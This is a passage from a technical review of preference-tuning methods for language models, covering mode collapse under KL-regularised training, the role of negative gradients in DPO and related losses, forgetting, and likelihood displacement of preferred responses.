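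A margin can also widen without concentrating probability. If two good outputs have probabilities of 0.3 each and a bad one has 0.4, a gradient-ascent step of size 1 against the bad output gives 0.393, 0.393 and 0.213. Each good output's log-probability margin over the bad one has grown by 0.9, and the two good outputs are still equally likely. The update is useful, but it isn't mode-seeking in either sense.

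The lemma has a stronger part, which says that the penalty makes the preferred response itself more likely than it would otherwise be. This requires the average of g_w · g_l to be zero or negative. For two tokens with independent logits, the condition becomes

p_w + p_l ≥ Σ_j p_j²

which is the small-step threshold for squeezing in another form. In the earlier squeezing example, the condition fails if the preferred token is C and the dispreferred one is D, so the penalty on D pulls C down. Pairs of similar responses can break the condition too.

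The claim that freed probability goes mainly to the current mode appears in the text before the lemma, but the lemma doesn't prove it. The softmax arithmetic supports the claim when a penalty acts alone. In DPO, though, where the two responses first differ, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every token except the two that differ. For one-token answers, the relative probabilities of the other answers therefore don't change. Any drift towards the mode has to come from later tokens or from shared weights.

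Part of the difficulty is that "mode" changes meaning during the argument. In the textbook account, modes are peaks of the target distribution. In the passage on contrastive losses, the mode is the response the current model makes most likely. Elsewhere in the paper, mode-seeking means concentrating probability on a subset of high-reward responses. These meanings agree if the model's most likely response is a good one, but if it is wrong, moving probability to it makes the model worse.

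Other researchers have given DPO the opposite label. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) argues that DPO minimises forward KL, and proposes a different loss to obtain the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. *Cal-DPO* (2024) proves that the contrastive term in its own loss minimises forward KL "but with negative gradients", and adds a calibration term to make the whole loss mode-seeking. DPO can be read as minimising forward KL because its loss is a cross-entropy on the annotator's choice between two responses, and cross-entropy equals forward KL plus a constant. But this divergence is between two-way choices, and doesn't determine how probability should spread over all the other responses the model could write. A loss can therefore have both a negative gradient and a forward-KL interpretation. For contrastive losses, "mode-seeking" is best read as a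 description of how they sometimes behave, because the mathematics doesn't establish it in general.

Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge some of these gaps. They derive no rigorous statistical guarantees, and to their knowledge nobody has fully studied the negative gradient in theory. They conjecture that its real benefit may be a learning signal with lower variance, which would have little to do with modes. They also did not examine how reward model quality affects their results.

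### When the target itself is narrow

The standard view in preference tuning is that reverse KL reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) takes this view and proposes versions of DPO based on other divergences. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They think language models are flexible enough that the textbook contrast between forward and reverse KL mostly doesn't apply, and they ask what the target distribution looks like if training reaches it.

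For reinforcement learning with the usual reverse-KL penalty, the target is the same q as before. The normalising constant cancels when one compares two answers, which leaves

log( q(y_1)/q(y_2) ) = log( π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2) ) + ( r(y_1) - r(y_2) )/β

Small differences in reward therefore become exponentially larger differences in probability. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, one scores 0.1 more, and β is 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value. The better answer is then about 10^43 times more likely under the target, so a perfectly trained model would give practically one answer.

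If two answers have the same reward, as all correct answers to a maths problem usually do, the second term is zero. The ratio of their probabilities then stays what it was under the reference model, whatever the value of β, so an unusual correct solution never becomes more likely relative to a common one. When the rarer answer has the higher reward, which answer is more likely depends on β. In one simulation, the answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of -4.05 and -5.95. The formula predicts that they are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13, and the trained model's more likely answer did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

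*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same target. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because q gives some probability to every output that the reference model does. It does, but a probability of 10^-43 is too small to help in practice. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a lower bound on the probability that the target gives to the best problem-solving strategy. For example, if the reference model uses that strategy 1% of the time, its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least 0.1, and β is 0.01, then the target uses it at least 99.6% of the time.

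Replacing the reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL one doesn't guarantee variety either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the target becomes

q_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ - r(y) )

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference ratio. They also show that, in general, training with this penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. The intuition that forward KL covers all modes therefore doesn't carry over to a reward objective with a forward-KL penalty.

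But the two penalties can differ greatly in degree. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1, and β = 0.001. The better answer becomes about 200 times more likely than the other under the forward-KL target, and about 10^43 times more likely under the reverse-KL target. Both targets are narrow, but under the forward-KL one a user would still see the second answer about once in 200 tries. The original version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* says that coverage depends mainly on factors other than the type of KL. The revised abstract, for ICLR 2026, is more careful and calls the penalty's role "more nuanced" than generic mode-seeking or mode-covering.

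GX-Chen and colleagues tested their account by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which was the more likely answer before training. Their formula explains why training didn't help the rarer answer, but not why so many runs stopped producing it. With equal rewards, the target distribution keeps the original ratio between the two answers, so it could never make 2 more likely than 1, as the remaining collapsed runs seem to have done. The path that training took must also have affected the result.

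Their remedy, MARA, changes the target. It adjusts the reward of every sufficiently good answer to offset differences in reference probability, so that the target gives all the good answers equal probability. With MARA, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The gains were less certain on a creative-writing task. The average number of clearly distinct answers was 3.96 with GRPO, 4.62 with MARA and a forward-KL penalty, and 4.14 with MARA and a reverse-KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of diversity in meaning didn't improve.

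### Collapse without a KL penalty

Two papers from 2026 locate the cause in the reward term. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model with independent logits that simply maximises its average reward. For infinitely small steps, the ratio between outputs i and j changes at the rate

d/dt log( p_i/p_j ) = p_i a_i - p_j a_j

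where a is the advantage. If two outputs have the same positive advantage, the likelier one gains on the other, because its probability multiplies its own update. The same multiplier appears in the reverse-KL formula, but here there is no KL term at all.

The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the two good outputs had probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, and the bad one had 0.88. If the good outputs earn a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, solving the equation shows that the ratio between the good outputs rises from 5 to 33 by the time the model is right 90% of the time, and to 107 by the time it is right 99% of the time. At that point the second good output has a probability of about 0.009, less than half its starting value, even though every sample of it earned the full reward.

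The equation from Sinha and colleagues describes training on reward alone, so they overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable and say that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation. A KL penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards the reference model's. At the optimum described by GX-Chen and colleagues, the ratio in this example would be 5 again. The collapse in the test with 1 and 2 suggests that real training often doesn't reach that optimum.

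Sinha and colleagues remove the multiplier by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the batch. On a small grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO ended up in one region, while the modified version reached all four. Both runs included a bonus for random exploration, so lack of exploration alone doesn't explain the difference.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, also removed the KL penalty and found that sampling was a cause of collapse. When every correct answer earns the same reward, a model that always gives one correct answer scores as well as a model that gives them all equally often, so which one training produces depends on chance. In a toy problem with three correct outputs that started out equally likely, GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one because random differences in the first samples grew with each update. Once an answer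 becomes rare, it is also hard to recover. If its probability is 0.01 and the model samples eight answers, it has less than an 8% chance of appearing at least once.

These results count against the explanation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which attributes collapse in GRPO and similar methods to their minimising reverse KL. Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers is equally good, so there is no single target from which to measure a divergence, yet collapse still happens. With or without the penalty, on-policy training gives extra weight to outputs the model already samples often. This effect fits Tajwar and colleagues' sense of mode-seeking better than the textbook one, and it doesn't require a negative gradient.

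### Evidence that direction matters

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) still maintains that the type of divergence is a neglected key to preventing loss of diversity, and some experiments suggest that it matters. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that reverse KL gave better results in mathematics. The suggested reason is that forward KL kept the model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its predictions are, higher than was useful. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' formulas, in which both penalties can give a narrow target but the reverse-KL target is much narrower.

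The contrast is clearest in distillation, where a small student model imitates the probabilities of a larger teacher. The conditions are close to the textbook ones because the KL divergence is the whole loss and the student may be too small to match its target. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), students trained with reverse KL were consistently more accurate at mathematics than those trained with forward KL. But with long responses, the reverse-KL students' entropy fell close to zero, and they were more likely to stall or get worse during later GRPO training. In one setting, a student trained with forward KL improved from roughly 31% to 36% during GRPO, while one trained with reverse KL started higher and finished at about the same level.

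Even in distillation, reverse KL doesn't always narrow a distribution. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that the mode-seeking bias fades when the gap between student and teacher is too large. It shows that when the teacher's predictions are nearly flat, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and makes the student's predictions more spread out than the teacher's. Its experiments with large language models found no such increase on average, so the effect may be rare in practice.

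## When pushing down helps: the experiments

Tajwar and colleagues proposed mode-seeking to explain the results of a series of experiments. The results hold even if that explanation is wrong. They began with small problems in which they could choose where the best answers lay, then moved to ordinary preference data. They expected negative gradients to matter most when the reference model rarely gives the best answers.

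### A toy problem with two reward peaks

The simplest problem is a bandit, a task where the model makes one choice and gets one score. The prompt is a single token, and the answer is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Each token has a fixed reward of at most 1, and an answer's reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. The true reward is known, so errors in a reward model cannot affect the result.

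The reference model favours tokens numbered around 15. The reward peaks at token 70 in one version of the task and at token 20 in the other. Tajwar and colleagues' formulas imply that the reference model is about eight times as likely to produce token 20 as token 70. A ten-token answer made up only of token 20 is therefore about a billion times as likely as one made up only of token 70.

The experiments used ten answers per prompt, sampled from the reference model, and trained offline without drawing new ones. IPO generally earned more reward than best-of-N or RWR, which have no negative gradient. Its lead over RWR was smaller when the reward peaked among answers the reference model was likely to produce. In that setting, best-of-N beat IPO when answers were one token long.

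These methods differ in more than the negative gradient, so the researchers also added a penalty to best-of-N directly:

L = -log π(y_best) + β Σ log π(y_j)

The sum runs over the nine answers that did not score highest, and β was usually 1. They compare this term to unlikelihood, but it is gradient ascent, and the loss fell towards minus infinity. To prevent this, they penalised an answer only while its probability was above a threshold. With the penalty, best-of-N improved substantially in both versions of the task and closed much, but not all, of its gap to IPO.

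At the first training step, the ten answers come from the model being trained, so their gradients average to zero, as in REINFORCE. If the threshold excludes none of them, pushing nine answers down has the same average effect as pushing the best one up a second time. Doubling the step gives no advantage, since the researchers tuned the learning rate for each experiment. The penalty's benefit must therefore come from less noisy updates, as they conjecture, or from later steps, when the model no longer resembles the one that generated the samples.

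### Rewarding length

The next experiments used language models but kept the reward simple by basing it on the length of the answer. There were three tasks:

- **Min Length:** shorter answers are better, and the ideal length is zero. The reference model rarely writes very short answers.
- **Mode Length:** the best answers are those closest to 203, the average length in the data. The reference model already writes many answers of about this length.
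- **Skew Length:** shorter answers are again better, but 95% of the training responses have been cut to lengths drawn from an exponential distribution. The other 5% come from the SFT model, so the data look quite different from what the reference model writes.

As Tajwar and colleagues expected, DPO produced much shorter answers than Pref-FT and offline RWR in Min Length and Skew Length, and all three performed similarly in Mode Length.

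The Min Length and Skew Length tasks favour methods that concentrate probability. In both, the perfect answer is empty, so a model can put all its probability on that answer without lowering its score. A task with many good answers could penalise the same behaviour.

Pref-FT also has a different target from DPO. It imitates the shorter answer in each pair, so even perfect training would leave it writing answers of that length. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes a related point about DPO's target. If the dispreferred responses come from the reference model and β is 1, the ideal DPO model simply reproduces the distribution of preferred responses, as supervised fine-tuning on them would. More generally, if the two responses are drawn independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the optimum is

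π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [ π_w(y) / π_l(y) ]^(1/β)

Suppose an answer is twice as common among preferred responses as among dispreferred ones. DPO multiplies the answer's probability under the reference model by 2 when β = 1, and by 2^10, or 1,024, when β = 0.1, before rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. Tajwar and colleagues tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, all of which give DPO a sharper target than Pref-FT. Their comparison therefore combines the effect of the negative gradient on training with the effect of a different target distribution.

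### Preference data

For a more realistic test, they trained Pythia-1.4B on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for preference fine-tuning. The reference model generated two answers to each prompt, and a "gold" reward model, standing in for human judges, picked the better one. They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, whose answers come from various models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Another reward model, based on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, scored the results.

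In the full-scale experiments, DPO raised the average reward more than Pref-FT did on both datasets. But the researchers could no longer choose how likely the best answers were under the reference model. They infer that these answers are usually unlikely, citing evidence that preference labels favour much longer responses. The full-scale results therefore don't test whether DPO does better because the best answers are unlikely. The evidence for that comes from the bandit and length tasks.

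The full-scale evidence has other limits. Learned reward models scored the answers, so a method could score higher by exploiting the models' mistakes. Most results appear only as curves, which makes the size of the advantage hard to judge. DPO may also have had more tuning, since the listed settings allow twenty combinations of learning rate and β for DPO but only four learning rates for Pref-FT.

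### What happened to the two likelihoods

Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the log-likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred responses on held-out data. DPO widened the margin between the two more than Pref-FT did in both full-scale experiments, but in a different way in each.

| Model and data | Method | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, AlpacaFarm | DPO | fell | fell further |
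| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | DPO | rose | fell |
| Both | Pref-FT | rose | rose |

Pref-FT raised the likelihood of dispreferred responses even though it never trained on them, as SFT did at first in Ren and Sutherland's experiments.

The researchers attribute the difference between the two DPO runs to model capacity and to how distinct the paired responses are. In AlpacaFarm, both answers came from the same small model. In UltraFeedback, a pair might contain one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, which are easier to tell apart. This explanation is plausible, but the runs also differed in model family, starting point and dataset, so we can't tell from them which factor mattered.

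The evidence that data size matters is better, because the researchers varied the number of prompts within the bandit problem. With few prompts, IPO made preferred answers more likely and dispreferred ones less likely. With more prompts, both became less likely, and the probability they lost went to answers outside the training data.

On AlpacaFarm, DPO improved the average reward while making the preferred responses less likely. It must therefore have made more likely other responses that were good, or at least better than the reference model's usual ones. Tajwar and colleagues call this extrapolation and warn that it can also produce bad responses.

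### Combining penalties with fresh samples

The same experiments tested on-policy sampling. Training on fresher samples improved results in Min Length and Skew Length but made little difference in Mode Length. It also helped RWR and REINFORCE on AlpacaFarm. With eight updates per sample instead of one, PPO performed about as well in Min Length but became unstable in Skew Length.

Tajwar and colleagues combined fresh samples with a contrastive loss by sampling several answers from the current model, ranking them with a reward model, and applying DPO or IPO to the resulting pairs. The table gives their results for the tasks where the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. The bandit column shows rewards, where higher is better, and the other columns show answer lengths, where lower is better. Brackets show the reported spread.

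| Method | Fresh samples | Negative gradient | Bandit | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | no | yes | 0.82 (0.04) | 1.0 (0.0) | 11.8 (14.0) |
| On-policy RWR | yes | no | 0.88 (0.01) | 65.5 (36.7) | 15.8 (9.3) |
| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 20.5 (25.4) | 15.8 (11.1) |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | yes | yes | 0.92 (0.01) | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Combining fresh samples with negative gradients was at least as good as using either alone in every task. The evidence that their benefits add up is strongest in the bandit, where the two methods that use both beat the methods that use only one. In Min Length, offline DPO already solved the problem, and adding fresh samples only cut its training time from 1.3 hours to 0.4. In Skew Length, PPO did no better than RWR on average, so a negative gradient doesn't guarantee an improvement. The spreads for several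 methods are also as large as the differences between them.

Tajwar and colleagues did not report on-policy DPO on full-scale preference data. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried a related procedure with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained it on UltraFeedback as usual. In a second version, they replaced the preferred responses with whichever of several samples from the reference model a reward model scored highest. They then sampled new preferred responses from the resulting model and trained it again.

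The version with improved responses beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, and the twice-trained model did so in 58.6%. The procedure changed both the source and the quality of the preferred responses, and the second round added training, so fresh sampling may not explain the whole gain. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* likewise argues that the quality of preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve. Once the two responses differ enough, making the dispreferred one worse may help little.

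### Probing the two halves of DPO

These experiments compare whole methods. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang and colleagues instead split a single method into its positive part, which pushes likelihoods up, and its negative part, which pushes them down.

They first train a model to the end and record its answers to held-out prompts. They then return to earlier checkpoints and ask whether each part of the update would have made those final answers more likely. If L_end is the ordinary prediction loss on the final answers and L is the part of the training loss under study, the score is

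δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

A positive score means a small training step on L would move the model towards its final answers, and a negative score means the step would move it away. Gradients add, so the scores for the two parts sum to the score for the whole update. The researchers also took training steps on copies of the models, and the scores predicted the change in L_end almost perfectly.

The method was applied to Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, both trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. For Pythia's answers to held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the positive part accounted for most of the model's movement towards those answers, and the negative part had no clear tendency to move it towards them. On prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, by contrast, the positive part moved both models towards their final answers early in training, while the negative part moved them away. Later the roles reversed, between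 steps 120 and 150 in Qwen's case.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part helps DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts more than it helps the model fit the training distribution. The probe supports this only indirectly, because it measures movement towards the answers a model eventually gives, which may not be good, and because the two datasets contain similar requests for help.

The researchers tested whether a part with a negative score was still useful by removing it. One set of runs used only the positive part early in training. The other started from a late DPO checkpoint and continued with only the negative part. Both changes lowered the models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of user instructions, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The researchers conclude that the penalty limits the upward push early in training, and the upward push limits the penalty later.

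The late result is unsurprising, since training on penalties alone often damages a model. The ablations don't include a more direct test of the generalisation claim, which would be to remove the negative part late in training and compare the model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar prompts.

A new version of DPO gives some further evidence. It starts with only the positive part, gradually shifts to the negative part, and can end with the negative part alone. For Qwen, the chosen schedule made this shift between steps 100 and 200. Several other schedules achieved win rates of 83.6–87.9% against the SFT model, compared with 72.1% for ordinary DPO. For Llama3-8B, the win rates were 69.5–77.5%, compared with 67.1% for ordinary DPO. The judge's scores were not corrected for answer length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

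In the early ablation, removing the penalty reduced the win rate at that stage, but the chosen Qwen schedule also omits it for the first 100 steps and still finishes ahead of ordinary DPO. One difference is that the schedule doubles the weight on the positive part. The early drop in win rate may also be temporary. Either way, the penalty does not seem necessary from the start.

The reversal also appeared in one run of on-policy DPO, so it doesn't depend on old data. In PPO, by contrast, the positive part consistently moved the model towards its final answers, while the negative part moved it away, which Wang and colleagues interpret as helping the model keep exploring alternatives. The usefulness of a negative gradient therefore seems to depend on the loss, the stage of training and where the best answers lie.

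### Learning a task and keeping old abilities

Some recent studies vary negative gradients and on-policy sampling separately. *Aletheia* (2026) does this with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters trained to judge code. RAFT, which trains only on successful samples from the current model, beat supervised training on a fixed set of successful answers, by a margin that shrank from 13.6% to 8.6% as the models grew. A version of GRPO that used somewhat older samples but also penalised bad ones beat RAFT at every size. For the medium and large models, offline DPO gave good results with much less compute.

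This is consistent with Tajwar and colleagues' conclusion that both ingredients help, and it suggests that fresh samples become less important as models grow. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found that GRPO beat training on correct answers alone by 10.9 percentage points on a counting task, and that resampling from the current model three times recovered only 3.2 of those points. The other 7.7 points can't all be credited to penalties, because GRPO drew new samples 300 times.

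The picture changes when researchers measure what a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO preserved old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy on the new task. To find out why, they compared four methods:

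| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a relative of DPO |
| Fresh samples | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |

The REINFORCE variant has no baseline, so it never pushes wrong answers down directly. Like GRPO, it still preserved old abilities better than the methods that train on fixed data. Both on-policy methods also stayed closer to the original model in KL divergence, a measure that predicted forgetting well across methods. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from training on fresh samples from the model, while Lai and colleagues, in a concurrent paper, had attributed it to negative examples.

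They also built an ideal supervised dataset for a small image-classification problem, choosing the correct labels that required the least change from the original model. Supervised training on this dataset used no negative gradient, yet it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also identifies on-policy data as the main reason that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Supervised training on samples from the initial model caused severe forgetting, but periodically refreshing the samples reduced it. REINFORCE without an advantage estimate improved performance on the new task less than GRPO did and caused about as little forgetting.

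## When preferred answers become less likely

When Tajwar and colleagues trained a model with DPO on AlpacaFarm, its average reward rose, but the preferred responses in the data became less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as occurring when both the preference loss and the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses are lower after training than before.

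Whether this matters depends on which responses gain probability. In the earlier pair, the preferred response quotes a definition of malaria and the dispreferred one is "I don't know". The displacement is benign if the quoted definition loses probability to an equally good definition in other words, but catastrophic if it loses probability to a much worse answer, such as a false definition.

### Why squeezing is not enough

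Ren and Sutherland suggested that squeezing makes preferred responses less likely. A penalty alone can do this. In the earlier example, where tokens A to D had probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, penalising D lowered C's probability from 0.090 to 0.062.

But DPO also pushes the preferred token up. Suppose that C is the preferred token and D the dispreferred one. The two pushes cancel for every other token, so with a step of size 1, C's logit rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and those of A and B stay where they are. C's probability rises from 0.090 to 0.213. For a small step of size s, the change is

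Δ log p_pref ≈ s (1 - p_pref + p_dis)

which is never negative. Razin and colleagues prove this for any model that keeps its hidden state for the prompt fixed during training. The hidden state is the list of numbers that the network computes from the text so far, and the last layer turns it into logits.

With one training pair and one-token answers, the preferred token's probability can fall only if training also changes the hidden state. The proof doesn't cover longer answers, where squeezing can still contribute.

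### How the hidden state can move the wrong way

Each token i has an output vector W_i, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state h:

z_i = W_i · h

DPO moves the hidden state h in the direction W_pref - W_dis, since that widens the gap between the two logits fastest. This changes each token's logit in proportion to W_i · (W_pref - W_dis), where W_i is the token's output vector. The logit rises if this product is positive, which may not be the case for the preferred token.

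Suppose the preferred token is "No", the dispreferred token is "Never", and their output vectors differ only in a component that measures how strongly negative a word is. This component is 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and -1 for "Yes". Subtracting the "Never" vector from the "No" vector gives -1 in this component, so DPO makes the hidden state less negative in meaning.

| Token | Negativity | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
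|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0.60 | -1 | 0.21 |
| Never | 2 | 0.10 | -2 | 0.01 |
| Yes | -1 | 0.30 | +1 | 0.78 |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more. The example leaves out the change in the output vectors, which always helps the preferred token. Whether that change outweighs the effect shown in the example depends on the sizes of the vectors and the hidden state.

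Razin and colleagues show that, in general, the preferred token is pulled down more strongly when its output vector has a large dot product with that of the dispreferred token, and when the output vectors of other likely tokens point along the difference between the two. They found that in Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a length of 0.16 along the vector for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. In OLMo-1B, the two lengths were 1.62 and 2.26. Because directions in this space often correspond to meanings, a push along such a difference can favour words that have little to do with "No".

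The theory assumes that training can adjust each hidden state freely, although in a real network the hidden states all depend on shared weights. It also describes only the direction of change at a given moment, so it can't predict the end result of training.

### Training on a single prompt

To test the theory in the simplest case, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model would make a certain statement. They fine-tuned three models to give one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one randomly chosen prompt with single-token preferred and dispreferred answers. They repeated the DPO run for up to ten prompts.

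Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. IPO gave similar results for some pairs and much smaller falls for others.

These figures record the largest fall between any two steps of training, not the change from start to end. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5. By step 25 it had lost nearly all of that, and " no" (a different token because of the space) had gained 0.90. At step 100, " No" and " no" had the largest gains. In Gemma-2B, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44 at some point but finished 0.84 above where it had started, so it doesn't count as displacement under the paper's definition.

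In every combination of model and token pair for which Razin and colleagues list the gains, the largest gains at step 100 went to the preferred word or another spelling of it. The experiment shows that DPO can move probability to an answer with the opposite meaning, even with one prompt and two tokens. It doesn't show that the shift lasts, but a developer who stopped training early could stop while it is still present.

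### Gradients that point the same way

For longer responses, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition that doesn't depend on any particular layer. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, as in the lemma about margins. A DPO step changes the log-likelihoods by approximately

- Preferred: C ( ‖g_w‖² - g_w · g_l )
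- Dispreferred: C ( g_w · g_l - ‖g_l‖² )

where C is the learning rate times DPO's weight. Each change contains the other response's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The margin grows by C ‖g_w - g_l‖², so a small enough step can't shrink it, but the loss doesn't control either response separately.

Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6, so their dot product is 1.2. With C = 1, the preferred log-likelihood falls by 0.2 and the dispreferred one by 2.8, so the margin grows by 2.6. If the lengths were swapped, both log-likelihoods would rise. The preferred log-likelihood falls only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the dispreferred one is longer. Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred gradient was longer. This may be because the dispreferred response has more tokens, or less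 likely ones, which produce larger gradients.

When two responses are worded similarly, their gradients can align. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ in one word and then continue identically. The preferred word becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, but the shared words that follow can become less likely even in the preferred response. Suppose that the next shared word has probability 0.95 after the preferred word and 0.90 after the dispreferred one. DPO pushes its logit up by 0.05 in the first context and down by 0.10 in the second. If the network treats the two contexts alike, the net push is -0.05, and every further shared word can lower the preferred response's probability more.

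This argument assumes that the shared words are more likely after the preferred word, which Yuan and colleagues take from Pal and colleagues' *Smaug* (2024). Yuan's group tested the argument's prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answer was only "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", it became less likely, and its probability fell further when the continuation was "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the identical words were often almost parallel.

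### A similarity score for preference pairs

Computing two full gradients for each pair in a dataset is expensive. Razin and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l - ‖H_w‖²

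This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden states in place of gradients. The two are similar because the gradient of a response's log-likelihood with respect to the output vectors combines the response's hidden states with its prediction errors. The dot product of two such gradients is a sum of dot products between hidden states, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the errors. CHES sets all these coefficients to one, which is a rough simplification, since Razin and colleagues found that only about 69% of them were positive.

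"Unintentional Unalignment" ranked the preference pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B were then trained with DPO on each subset separately. The higher a subset's scores, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, and the two orderings matched exactly for all three models. On the lowest-scoring subset, preferred responses became more likely. Results were similar on the AlpacaFarm dataset and with IPO in place of DPO.

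Razin and colleagues also ranked the pairs by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and by the similarity of the last hidden states alone. Neither ranking predicted displacement. The preferred responses became more likely in nearly all of the subsets based on these rankings.

The CHES score partly measures response length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states of paired UltraFeedback responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. The dispreferred response was often the longer one in pairs with high scores and the shorter one in pairs with low scores. Length may therefore explain some of the score's success, and the comparison with edit distance doesn't rule this out.

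### Rival explanations

Earlier researchers had proposed other causes. Tajwar and colleagues pointed to limited model capacity, larger datasets and similar responses. Pal and colleagues blamed pairs with nearly identical wording. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) suspected the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO.

In Razin and colleagues' single-prompt experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair with one-token answers still showed large falls in the preferred answer's probability. Limited capacity, multiple examples and shared wording therefore can't be necessary for displacement, though they may make it worse. Razin and colleagues prove that extra examples can do so even when they don't contradict each other. If training on one prompt raises the probability of a token that is already fairly likely for a second prompt, the second prompt's preferred token can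 lose probability to it.

Kim and colleagues found that one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, while the likelihood of unrelated responses barely changed. A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. But after one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to semantic correlations, meaning that an update aimed at one response also changes the likelihood of others with related content.

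Their theory also implies that without such spillover, if every response had its own independent likelihood, a training step would raise a response's likelihood whenever the response wins comparisons more often than the model's implicit reward predicts. This is always true of a response that has won its only comparison. Most preference datasets compare each response only once, so falls in the likelihood of preferred responses must come mainly from what the responses share.

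Kim and colleagues trained for one step in their single-pair experiment, while Razin and colleagues trained for a hundred and often saw the preferred token's probability rise before it fell. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict.

The evidence against prior supervised training as the cause is weaker. Razin and colleagues repeated the single-prompt experiment on models without such training and again found that the preferred token's probability fell. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.99 to 0.00 partway through the run. But in most of these runs the preferred token finished well above its starting probability, and "Sure" ended 0.99 higher than it began.

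A short calculation suggests why supervised training should matter. If one samples answers from the reference model, the average change in their log-likelihood is

average of log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) = -D_KL(π_ref ‖ π)

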